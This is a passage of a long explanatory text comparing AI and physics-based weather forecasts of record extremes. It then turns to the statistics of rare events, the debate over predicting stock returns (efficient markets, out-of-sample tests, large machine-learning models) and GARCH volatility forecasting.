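There was no evidence that GraphCast could extrapolate beyond its training data. It did poorly on five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, close to the most extreme rain of this kind anywhere in the hemisphere. A storm that is unprecedented for one city can still resemble many storms elsewhere in a global model's training data.

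### Every land record of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted local records over all land outside Antarctica instead of using case studies. For each grid box and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and treated any more extreme value in 2020 as a record. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

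The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model. Over all days, the AI models did better at most lead times, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models also forecast too few record-breaking events. They found the same ranking in 2018.

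The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's errors stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it only slightly underestimated large heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the old record. If a model could never forecast above 40°C, its forecast would be at least 1 degree too low at 41°C and at least 3 degrees too low at 43°C.

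### Why equations can reach further

A physics-based model has no such cap, because its equations apply equally on either side of a record. For example, a damp field might evaporate 4 mm of water on a summer day, which takes about 10 million joules per square metre. Once the soil is dry, that energy heats the air instead, enough to warm the lowest two kilometres by more than 4 degrees. A rule fitted to summers in which the soil never dried out would miss this extra heat, but a physics-based model accounts for it because its equations conserve energy.

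Physics-based models can still fail on extremes. Their approximate formulas for clouds and soil may work well in ordinary weather but badly in extreme weather, and their grids are too coarse to represent the heaviest rain. In August 2025, ECMWF's model correctly placed a band of rain along the coast of southern China but forecast less than 100 mm a day near Hong Kong. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong* (2025) reports that the forecast amount was the wrong order of magnitude.

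Physics-based models can also be less accurate than AI models on timing. In December 2022 a cold front on the US High Plains cut the temperature by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models forecast its arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models smoothed out the sharp temperature change that made the front exceptional.

### Two disputed comparisons

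Several groups replied to Zhang and colleagues in 2026 that their test was unfair, because the AI models in it forecast an average of the plausible futures. Suppose the plausible temperatures for tomorrow form a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The chance of breaking the record is 16 percent, but a model that forecasts the average will predict 38°C, which is below the record.

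On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so this ideal forecast looks 3 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it looks nearly 5 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, conclude that errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken do not by themselves show that a model cannot extrapolate.

The averaging explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on record days. A single physics-based run represents one plausible future. In the example, such runs would also average 38°C on the record days, so their forecasts would be just as far off on average.

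For temperature, the choice of reference data may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against each dataset in turn. On the temperature records of 2020, the AI models did better than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES did better when scored against ECMWF's starting states, as it had in a similar check by Zhang and colleagues. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, which is better evidence of a real weakness in the AI models.

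*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model before comparing them. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even for record-breaking events. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the method fits the correction to the same data used for scoring, so forecasters may not achieve the full gain in practice.

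### AI ensembles and record heat

The newer AI ensembles can give a record some probability even when their average forecast stays below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022.

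Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI ensembles. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some, because the test includes only days that turned out extreme. In London, 36 hours before the record heat of 19 July, every ECMWF member forecast temperatures that were too low, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to what occurred.

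The AI ensembles' lead was smaller when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. ECMWF's ensemble missed 62 to 63 percent of the station records, and the AI ensembles missed 50 to 52 percent. ECMWF's ensemble missed more partly because its forecasts differ too little from one another near the ground. A simple statistical correction cut the share it missed to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for the corrected AI ensembles, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often.

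Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble when the threshold was the old heat record. They scored 55 to 62 percent better when the threshold was raised above that record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in that month's maximum.

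Such extreme heat occurred in only 28 cases, though, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, perhaps partly because its model's climate differs from that of ERA5, the dataset used to define the records. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18 percent worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

The evidence for wind is weaker. Some AI ensembles lost their lead over ECMWF's ensemble on extreme wind records in forecasts ten days ahead, and one did worse throughout. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the positions of about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but still made their peak winds too weak.

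These results show that AI ensembles can forecast record heat in a particular place. They do not contradict the experiment with the deleted cyclones, because a temperature that is unprecedented in London is common elsewhere. An event with no close match anywhere in the training data would be a harder test, and few such events have occurred.

### Supplying the missing examples

Researchers are trying to make up for the missing examples by simulating extremes. In rare-event sampling, they run many copies of a physics-based simulation, stop the ones heading for ordinary weather and make more copies of those heading for an extreme. By tracking how many they stop and copy, they can also estimate how rare the extreme is. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) describes using an AI model to help choose which simulations to stop and which to copy. The simulated extremes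 could then be added to the training data.

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from real storms instead. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to its starting state until their weather model turned it west into the US East Coast, as Sandy had turned in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. How realistic such storms are depends on the model that generates them.

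Combining AI and physics-based models already improves some forecasts. An AI model can forecast the large-scale flow, and a detailed physics-based model can calculate the rain within it. In a test on the floods in northern China in July 2023, this combination extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days, according to Messori and colleagues.

### The odds of something that has not happened

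An engineer designing a storm drain needs to know how often extreme rain will fall, not whether it will fall next week. Counting past events gives any rainfall above the record a probability of zero, so engineers fit a curve to the largest rainfall from each year and extend it beyond the data.

Suppose a town has 40 years of measurements, and the wettest day of the year averages 60 mm with a standard deviation of 20 mm. A common choice for yearly maximums is the Gumbel distribution. Fitted to these two numbers, it gives the chance that a year's wettest day will exceed x millimetres:

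P = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − 51)/15.6))

For 150 mm, P is about 0.00175, or 1 in 570. Engineers call 570 years the return period of a day this wet. The town has a 5 percent chance of at least one such day in the next 30 years.

The estimate is very uncertain. Another 40 years of the same climate would have produced a slightly different average and standard deviation, and extending the curve magnifies the difference. The usual formula for this sampling error gives a 95 percent range of about 70 to about 4,800 years.

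The estimated return period also depends on the choice of curve. A curve with the same average and standard deviation but a slightly heavier tail gives a return period of about 250 years. Forty years of data cannot show which curve is right, because they contain almost no information about the tail.

Warming makes the fit even less reliable because the climate changed during the 40 years of the record. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree of warming. If the heaviest rain increases at the same rate, 1.4 degrees of warming makes it 10 percent heavier, and the return period of a 150 mm day falls from 570 years to about 240. A fit that treats all 40 years alike roughly describes the climate in the middle of the record, some 20 years ago. Statisticians can let the curve shift with temperature, but they must then estimate the size of the shift from the same short record.

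Temperature records already show that the climate is changing. In a stable climate, the fortieth year of measurements would have a 1 in 40 chance of setting a heat record and about the same chance of setting a cold record. Zhang and colleagues counted nearly five heat records for every cold record in 2020.

Some events have too little data for any such estimate. ClimaMeter's *2024/04/16 Dubai Floods* (2024) looked for past weather patterns like the one behind the floods, to see how they had changed. It reported low confidence in the results because the event was "largely unique in the data record".

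Simulating thousands of years of weather reduces the sampling error but adds the model's own errors. AI models could run such simulations with very little computing power, but Sun and colleagues warn that the simulations may not reduce the error for the rarest storms. If an AI model cannot produce storms stronger than those in its 40 years of training data, simulating 10,000 years with it will not show how often stronger storms occur.

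## The direction of the stock market

Analysts forecast the direction of the stock market by trying to predict the equity premium, which is the return on a broad index of shares minus the interest on safe short-term government debt. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, calculated that the premium averaged 4.85 percent a year in the United States from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points. Many people try to predict this variation because anyone who could predict a good part of it would soon become rich.

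### Why a predictable rise should vanish

Traders who foresee a rise buy at once, which uses it up. In 1965 the American economist Paul Samuelson turned this argument into a theorem. He considered a futures contract, in which two traders agree today on the price of wheat to be delivered later. Let X be the price of wheat on the delivery date, and let Eₜ(X) be the best forecast of X from everything known at time t. Suppose competition keeps the contract's price Pₜ equal to that forecast. Then today's best forecast of tomorrow's price is

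Eₜ(Pₜ₊₁) = Eₜ(Eₜ₊₁(X)) = Eₜ(X) = Pₜ

The middle step holds because nobody can expect to raise a good forecast later. A forecaster who expected to raise it tomorrow would raise it today.

For example, suppose wheat will cost 120 after a bad harvest and 80 after a good one, and the two are equally likely. The contract costs 100 today. Next month a crop report will put the chance of a bad harvest at either 70 percent or 30 percent, with equal odds, so the price will rise to 108 or fall to 92. The average of those is 100, so traders cannot expect to profit from knowing that the report will move the price.

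Samuelson's theorem applies to the price of a futures contract, not the price of wheat itself, which can rise predictably as last year's harvest is used up. He showed what follows if traders forecast correctly, and warned that this did not prove that real markets work well.

Unlike his wheat contract, shares should drift upwards in price, because investors want a reward for the risk of holding them. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) uses rough figures of 5 percent a year for this reward and 15 percent for volatility. Over a single trading day, the drift is then about 0.02 percent, while a typical move is nearly 1 percent. The drift is also hard to measure, because the error in an average over T years is 15/√T percentage points. An investor therefore needs 36 years of returns before the average is twice its error.

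### From Bachelier to Fama

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier argued in his doctoral thesis that a speculator's expected profit is zero, because every trade has a buyer who expects a rise and a seller who expects a fall. He described bond prices as a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last. Economists ignored the thesis for half a century.

Alfred Cowles, an American investor, began checking professional forecasters after the crash of 1929. He reported in 1933 that about 7,500 share recommendations by 16 financial services had done worse than the average share by 1.43 percent a year. He also checked the editorials of William Peter Hamilton of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had announced 90 changes in the market's outlook between 1904 and 1929, and found that 45 were right. In 1953 the British statistician Maurice Kendall examined 22 series of share and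 commodity prices, most of them weekly, and found that past changes were almost no help in predicting the next one.

In 1970 the Chicago economist Eugene Fama collected such results under the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so that nobody can use it to earn more than the reward for risk. He distinguished three forms by the information they cover:

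| Form | Information that prices already reflect | Evidence Fama reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | For 30 large US companies, the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged about 0.03 |
| Semi-strong | All public information | Prices rose before companies split their shares, but on average not afterwards |
| Strong | All information, including secrets | Company insiders and some exchange traders did profit from private knowledge |

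A correlation of 0.03 means that yesterday's price change accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in today's. Fama concluded that the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms of the efficient market hypothesis well, and that the strong form was false in some cases.

Markets cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected its results, and prices would then stop reflecting them. Some profit has to remain to pay those who do the research.

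### Every test needs a model of risk

Suppose an analyst finds a trading rule that earned 9 percent a year when the market earned 7. The extra return may come from a mistake in prices, or it may be fair compensation for holding shares when they are riskiest. To tell these apart, the analyst needs a model of how much return investors should expect for each risk. If the rule earned more than the model predicts, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and the analyst cannot tell which from this test. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem.

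The assessment of Hamilton's record depends on whether it accounts for risk. Cowles calculated that an investor who followed the editorials would have earned 12 percent a year, compared with 15.5 percent from holding shares, and judged the editorials a failure. In 1998 Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Alok Kumar reassessed them, taking into account how often Hamilton had told readers to stay out of the market. An investor who followed his advice would have borne much less risk, and the returns were good for that level of risk.

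### Evidence against the random walk

In 1988, Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay tested whether US stock prices follow a random walk by comparing the variance of one-week and two-week returns. If weekly returns are independent, the two-week variance is twice the one-week variance. From 1962 to 1985, it was 2.6 times as large for an index that weighted every stock equally. That implies a correlation of 0.3 between one week's return and the next, enough to predict 9 percent of the variation in weekly returns. For an index weighted by company size, the correlation was only 0.08, enough to predict less than 1 percent.

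The gap between the two indexes suggests that the pattern came mostly from small companies. Their shares may not trade for days, so their recorded prices react late to news. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that this delay could explain only part of the correlation. They did not conclude that the market was inefficient, because a reward for risk that changes over time can also make returns predictable. They later found that prices from 1986 to 1996 were closer to a random walk, and noted that trading firms had been exploiting such patterns in the meantime. Samuelson's argument would lead us to expect such trading to weaken the patterns.

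Robert Shiller of Yale attacked the hypothesis from another side in 1981. If a share's price is the best forecast of the value of its later dividends, it should vary less than that value does, just as good temperature forecasts vary less than the temperatures themselves. In symbols, the value V equals the price P plus a forecast error that is unrelated to P, so

variance of V = variance of P + variance of the error

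Shiller calculated V from the dividends that US companies paid between 1871 and 1979, assuming that investors always require the same return. Prices were 5 to 13 times more volatile than news about dividends could justify.

Critics replied that companies deliberately keep dividends smooth, which makes V look steadier than the businesses behind it. They also objected that Shiller measured both series against a fixed long-run trend, when dividends may wander without one. These objections shrink the excess, but the assumption of a constant required return is the one that matters most. A standard formula for the price of a share shows why. If investors require a return r and the dividend D grows at a rate g for ever, then

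P = D/(r − g)

If dividends grow at 2 percent a year and investors require a return of 7 percent, a share costs 20 times its dividend. If the required return falls to 6 percent, the share costs 25 times its dividend, so its price rises by a quarter without any news about dividends.

### Forecasts from valuation

Rearranging the formula gives r = D/P + g, so shares that are expensive relative to their dividends should return less in future, unless dividends grow faster. John Campbell and Shiller confirmed this in 1988 with more than a century of US data. They found that the ratio of share prices to company earnings, with earnings averaged over ten years or more, accounted for only a few percent of the variation in returns over one year but more than a third over ten years.

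Forecasts of stock returns improve over longer periods because expected returns change slowly, so their departures from the average add up faster than noise does. Suppose expected returns vary by 3 percentage points from year to year and actual returns by 18. The R² over one year is (3/18)², or about 3 percent. If a tenth of any departure from the average fades each year, the departures over ten years add up to about 6.5 times the first year's, while ten years of noise is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large as one year's. The R² over ten years is then about 12 percent.

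A long horizon leaves few separate periods for testing a forecast. A century holds only ten decades, and a valuation ratio may stay high for most of one, so a strong correlation can arise by luck. Campbell and Shiller wrote that their regression, using prices from early 1997, implied a large fall in inflation-adjusted share prices over the next ten years. By that measure, prices in January 2007 were more than 40 percent higher, although the market had crashed in between.

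Fama accepted that returns are partly predictable but did not think this makes markets inefficient. In his view, the return investors require changes over time. In a recession people fear for their jobs and demand a higher return to hold shares, so prices fall and later returns are high. Fama and Kenneth French reported in 1989 that expected returns are higher when business conditions are weak. Shiller instead holds that waves of optimism and pessimism move prices. Both accounts fit the data on prices and dividends, and Fama and Shiller shared a Nobel prize in 2013.

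Surveys can help to decide between Fama's explanation and Shiller's. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer found in 2014 that investors say they expect the highest returns after prices have risen, when valuations predict low returns. On Fama's account, those investors should know that they have accepted a lower return. The finding favours Shiller, though the people who answer surveys may not be the people who set prices.

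### Single shares and the whole market

Samuelson came to believe that investors price individual shares much more accurately than the market as a whole. A trader who thinks one oil company is overvalued can sell its shares and buy those of a similar company, then do the same with a hundred other pairs. If the trader is right a little more often than wrong, the errors largely cancel and the profits are steady. Somebody who thinks the whole market is overvalued has only one bet to make, has nothing similar to buy instead, and may wait ten years to be proved right. Competition to correct mispricing is therefore much weaker for the market as a whole.

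If prices are sensible, a company with a high price relative to its dividend should go on to raise its dividend faster. Jeeman Jung and Shiller tested this in 2005 with the 49 US companies whose shares had traded without a break since 1926. It was true on average of the individual companies, but not when they were combined into one portfolio. The test leaves out every company that failed or merged, and the portfolio result is based on only one history.

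### Which forecasts survived

By the early 2000s most economists accepted that dividends, interest rates and similar variables could predict the equity premium. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch then asked whether an investor could have used them at the time. For each date they fitted the forecasting rule to earlier data only and compared its forecast with the average premium up to then. A negative out-of-sample R² means that the investor would have forecast more accurately with that average.

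Goyal and Welch (2004) wrote in a draft that "not a single one" of the variables would have helped a real investor. In the slightly milder published version, they reported that most of the models had predicted poorly for 30 years, even in the data used to fit them, and that much of the earlier success came from the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

Defenders of the forecasts, among them Campbell and the Chicago economist John Cochrane, answered that out-of-sample tests throw away data and can therefore miss a real effect. Welch and Goyal agreed, provided the model is correct and stable. But nobody knows in advance whether it is, and out-of-sample errors are a good way to find out. A shortage of data should have made the forecasts worst in the early years, when there was least to learn from, but they were worst in the later years.

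The same test on newer variables appeared in 2024. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, examined 29 variables from 26 later papers along with the original 17, using data up to 2020. Their summary lists 54 results, because some variables appear more than once. In 38 of the 54, the out-of-sample R² is negative. Only five of the 46 variables have at least one result that is statistically significant both in the fitted data and, with a positive R², out of sample:

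- the interest rate on short-term government debt
- companies' investment relative to their capital
- accruals, the part of company profits not yet received in cash
- companies' cash flow
- growth in consumer spending at the end of the year

Because 46 predictors were tested, some of those that passed will have done so by luck. Cash flow had an out-of-sample R² of 5.2 percent in one of its two tests and −7.3 percent in the other. Accruals did best, with 16.7 and 12.5 percent, but those are forecasts of yearly returns, so there are few data points.

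### How a tiny R² can pay

Monthly forecasts of stock returns based on the short-term interest rate have an R² of only 0.14 percent. Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed in 2008 why a small R² can still matter to an investor. They compared it with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by its standard deviation.

Let m be the average monthly excess return and x the amount by which this month's forecast differs from it. Let s² be the variance of the part of returns that the forecast misses, and a the investor's aversion to risk. The standard rule is to put a share (m + x)/(as²) of one's wealth into the market. Multiplying this share by the expected return m + x and averaging over many months gives

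average excess return = (m² + variance of x)/(as²)

Dividing top and bottom by the total variance of returns turns this into

(S² + R²)/(a(1 − R²))

where S is the Sharpe ratio. An investor without a forecast earns S²/a. With a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.11, S² is 0.0121, so an R² of only 0.005 is already two-fifths as large. The ratio of the two returns is 0.0171/(0.995 × 0.0121), or 1.42. A monthly R² of 0.5 percent therefore raises the expected excess return by about 42 percent in proportion.

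Part of that gain is compensation for extra risk. With an average excess return of 0.5 percent a month, a standard deviation of 4.5 percent and a risk aversion of 3, an investor without a forecast always keeps 82 percent of their wealth in shares. With a forecast, that proportion typically varies between 30 and 135 percent, which sometimes means borrowing to buy shares. The risk of the portfolio rises by about a fifth, so the gain at equal risk is also about a fifth. The formula leaves out trading costs and holds only if the investor knows the true forecasting rule. If the investor has to estimate the rule, errors in the estimate can easily eliminate an R² of half a percent.

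### Twelve thousand numbers from twelve months

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that earlier forecasts failed because the models were too simple. Statisticians usually warn against a model with more adjustable numbers than data points, because it can fit the noise perfectly. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) instead advises using the largest model one can compute.

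The model starts from 15 familiar predictors, 14 from Welch and Goyal's data plus last month's market return. To make a new variable, or feature, a computer multiplies each predictor by a random weight, adds up the results, and takes the sine of the total. It makes up to 12,000 features this way. It then uses only the past 12 months of returns to fit the coefficients that turn these features into a forecast, one per feature.

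When a model has more than 12 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit 12 returns exactly, so the fitting method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose two features both equal 1 and their coefficients must add up to 2. The method uses (1, 1), which has a sum of squares of 2, rather than (2, 0), which has 4. With a thousand such features, each coefficient would be 0.002. As the number of features grows, the fit spreads over more and smaller coefficients, and the forecasts become less erratic. They are most erratic with exactly 12 features, because only one set of coefficients fits the data and the method must use it, however large the coefficients are.

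Malamud and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that a strategy based on such forecasts improves as the model grows. In US data from 1926 to 2020, the largest models reached an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Most of the return did not come from the strategy's exposure to the market, and its t-statistic of 2.9 makes luck an unlikely explanation if this was the only strategy anyone tried.

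### What the large model computes

The backlash was quick. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers that challenged the result. The most detailed came from Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, who worked out what the model does when it has far more features than months. Its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, and the weight on each month depends on how closely that month's predictors resemble today's. If d is the distance between the two sets of predictors, the similarity is approximately

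e^(−2d²)

At a distance of 0.5 the similarity is 0.61, at 1 it is 0.14, and at 1.5 it is 0.01.

This is the analogue method that Lorenz tried on weather maps, but it searches only 12 months of data. Most of the predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, change slowly, so the best match is nearly always last month. The model therefore trades as if recent returns will continue, a strategy called momentum. When the predictors have been volatile, all the distances grow, so the weights shrink and the model takes smaller positions. According to Nagel, the model does not learn from the data that this strategy works. It would follow it in any market with slow-moving predictors.

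Nagel tested this in three ways. First, he used a simple rule that gave the latest month a weight of 12, the one before it 11, and so on down to 1, and that bet less when the predictors had been volatile. It reproduced most of the large model's abnormal return. He then altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The large model kept betting on momentum and lost money, whereas a model that learned would have switched to betting on reversals. Finally, he scrambled the predictors in a way that removed most of their information about returns but kept their slow movement and the timing of their volatile spells. The model earned nearly the same abnormal return.

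Other critics looked at how Malamud and colleagues had set up the test. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of large models disappears if researchers include a constant term in the model and average the forecasts from different random draws before measuring their performance. Álvaro Cartea and colleagues showed that errors in the predictors can cancel the benefit of model size.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the challenges have little bearing on their findings. Yang (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, sets out their answers. They say they left out the constant on purpose, because a model that includes it mostly reproduces the well-known momentum effect. They argue that Buncic's result does not favour simplicity, because an average of many small models is in effect a large one. On the altered returns, they say that no model can be expected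 to find a pattern once someone has changed the target but not the predictors. They regard Nagel's simple rule as a summary of what the large model found.

They also tested the model with fake predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones and were related to one another in the same way. The model's forecasting power vanished, which seems to contradict Nagel's scrambling test. The two results may be compatible if the fake predictors, unlike Nagel's scrambled data, did not keep the dates on which the real predictors were volatile. That would suggest the profit came from those dates, which would be real information about the market, though much simpler than a pattern that needs 12,000 features. Nagel's altered data would still be strong evidence against the claim that the model learned the pattern from 12 months of returns.

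### Fitting noise without harm

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain why forecast errors can shrink as a model grows even if there is nothing to learn. "Benign overfitting" means that a very large model fits its training data exactly and still predicts well. In an idealised case where the features carry no information about returns, a model with c times as many features as months of training data adds a fraction 1/(c − 1) to the unavoidable squared error. With 12 months of data, 24 features double the error, 132 features raise it by 10 percent, and 12,000 features raise it by only 0.1 percent. The largest model has the smallest error because its forecast barely depends on the features.

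What remains, if the model includes a constant, is the average return of the past 12 months. Guo and colleagues compared the yearly Sharpe ratios of three strategies:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Bet in proportion to the past 12 months' average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Bet in proportion to the forecast from 12,000 features | 0.56 | 0.34 |

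The large model and the 12-month average did well before 1975 and badly afterwards. After Guo and colleagues adjusted for the returns of the 12-month average, the large model had no significant abnormal return in either period. They also replaced the model's predictors with blocks from randomly chosen dates, 100 times. The real predictors produced a lower Sharpe ratio than about two-thirds of these random substitutes.

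The original version without a constant is just as uneven over time. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, split its record into 15-year periods. Its average monthly return was 7 percent in 2005–2019 and 0.5 percent in 1975–1989, compared with 4 percent overall. The size of these returns means little because it depends on how large the bets are, but few investors could have kept to the strategy for 15 years while it earned an eighth of its long-run average. Coqueret and Laguerre attribute the swings to changes in how the predictors relate to returns, which a model cannot learn beforehand, however complex it is.

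### Predictability that nobody can learn

Kelly and Malamud have since made a bolder claim. With Zhimin Chen, they argue that the market is far more predictable than any model's record suggests, because models waste much of what they learn by fitting noise (Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*). Their argument applies to any forecast that is a weighted sum of past returns. Let σ² be the variance of the unpredictable part of returns, as a fraction of the total, and let L be the sum of the squared weights. The noise in past returns then adds Lσ² to the forecast's squared error, on top of the unavoidable σ². The measured error, 1 − R², must be at least as large as these two together:

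1 − R² ≥ σ²(1 + L)

The true predictability is 1 − σ², so

true predictability ≥ (R² + L)/(1 + L)

L depends only on the predictors, so a researcher can calculate it without looking at returns. If L is 2, a model that learned nothing should have an R² of about −2. If the model's R² is −1.7 instead, it did better than pure noise, and the formula gives a true predictability of at least 10 percent. For monthly US market returns, Chen and colleagues put this minimum at about 20 percent, while the best models achieve 1 to 2 percent.

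By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an R² of 20 percent would multiply an investor's expected excess return by about 22. One would expect competition to have removed such an opportunity long ago. Chen and colleagues answer that a pattern could survive competition if the available record is too short for investors to learn it. They also suggest that investors who react rationally to noisy estimates could produce the excess volatility that Shiller found.

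Bryzgalova (2026), discussing the paper in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, points out that the estimate is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. In the example above, changing R² from −1.7 to −1.8 lowers the minimum from 10 percent to under 7. Replacing one standard function with another when building the features changes the minimum for market returns from 19 percent to 9. Chen and colleagues also trim extreme months, including October 1987 and October 2008, although returns may be most predictable around crises.

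The derivation also assumes that the noise is equally strong in the training months and the test months, which is rarely true of share returns. If returns contain no signal, L is 2, and the noise variance is 15 percent lower in training than in testing, the model's R² is −2 × 0.85, or −1.7, and the formula gives 10 percent predictability when there is none. Chen and colleagues scale returns by their recent volatility, which should reduce this error but may not remove it.

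For now, the claim of 20 percent rests on the formula, and no published forecast comes near it. Large models may do better at choosing among thousands of shares, where they have far more data. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) reports gains there from searching 432 million candidate combinations. For timing the market, the fund manager AQR, where Kelly works, calls the improvements "real but modest" in its *Machine Learning*.

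## Volatility: the size of price moves, and whether markets are chaotic

According to Hsieh (1995), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Financial Markets*, one day's price change is almost uncorrelated with the next day's, but the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, are strongly correlated. So a 3 percent fall today is almost no help in predicting whether the market will rise or fall tomorrow, but it is good evidence that tomorrow's move will be larger than usual.

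### Large changes follow large changes

In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed that price changes are independent of one another and come from a distribution with extremely long tails. His main evidence was that the average squared daily change in cotton prices never settled down, even over longer and longer periods. On the last two pages he conceded that, contrary to the model, big moves in either direction usually came soon after other big moves, and small ones after small ones. He credited the economist Hendrik Houthakker with stressing this about cotton.

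Clustering produces some of the long tails. Suppose a market alternates between calm and turbulent spells that each last for weeks, and spends half its days in each type. Volatility is 0.5 percent a day in calm spells and 1.5 percent in turbulent ones, and price changes within each spell follow a bell curve. A move of more than 4.5 percent then happens about once in 740 days, compared with about once in 17,500 days if all the changes followed a single bell curve with the same overall variance.

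### A formula for tomorrow's volatility

In 1982 the American economist Robert Engle turned the clustering into a forecasting model. He worked with the variance, which is the square of volatility, and made each period's variance a weighted sum of recent squared surprises. His first application was to British inflation. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, extended the model by adding the previous variance to the sum. The simplest version, GARCH(1,1), needs only three numbers:

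next variance = ω + α × (today's return)² + β × (today's forecast variance)

Analysts choose ω, α and β to make the past returns as probable as possible. If ω = 0.01, α = 0.09 and β = 0.90, with returns in percent, the long-run variance V satisfies V = 0.01 + 0.99V, because a day's squared return equals that day's variance on average. That gives V = 1, or a volatility of 1 percent a day.

Now suppose the market falls 5 percent on a day when the forecast volatility was 1 percent. The next day's variance is

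0.01 + 0.09 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 3.16

and its square root is a volatility of about 1.8 percent. On a bell curve, the chance of a move of more than 3 percent has risen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 11. The formula squares the return, so a 5 percent rise would have given exactly the same forecast. It contains no information about whether the next move will be up or down.

The effect fades slowly. The forecast variance's excess over its long-run level shrinks by 1 percent with each further day ahead, so it takes about 69 trading days (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99) to halve. The forecast volatility is then still 1.4 percent.

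Applying the same formula repeatedly shows that the forecast is a weighted average, in which the long-run variance counts for 10 percent and past squared returns for the other 90 percent. Yesterday's squared return gets a weight of 9 percent, the one before it 8.1 percent, and so on, with each weight a tenth smaller than the last. One parameter therefore replaces the long list of separate weights that Engle's version would need.

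Engle and Patton (2001), in *What Good Is a Volatility Model?*, fitted the formula to daily returns on the Dow Jones index, an average of the share prices of 30 large US companies, over the 12 years to August 2000. They estimated its three parameters as 0.0082, 0.0399 and 0.9505. The half-life is about 73 days, close to that in the example, but a single day's price move counts for less than half as much. The same 5 percent fall would raise forecast volatility from its average of 0.9 percent to a little under 1.4 percent.

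A model like this forecasts the aftermath of a shock much better than the shock itself. On the morning of the 5 percent fall, the forecast was 1 percent. If moves followed a bell curve, one five times the forecast size would come about once in 7,000 years. Analysts often replace the bell curve with one that has longer tails, which makes such a day less improbable but does not help them predict when it will come.

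### Falls, and news with a date

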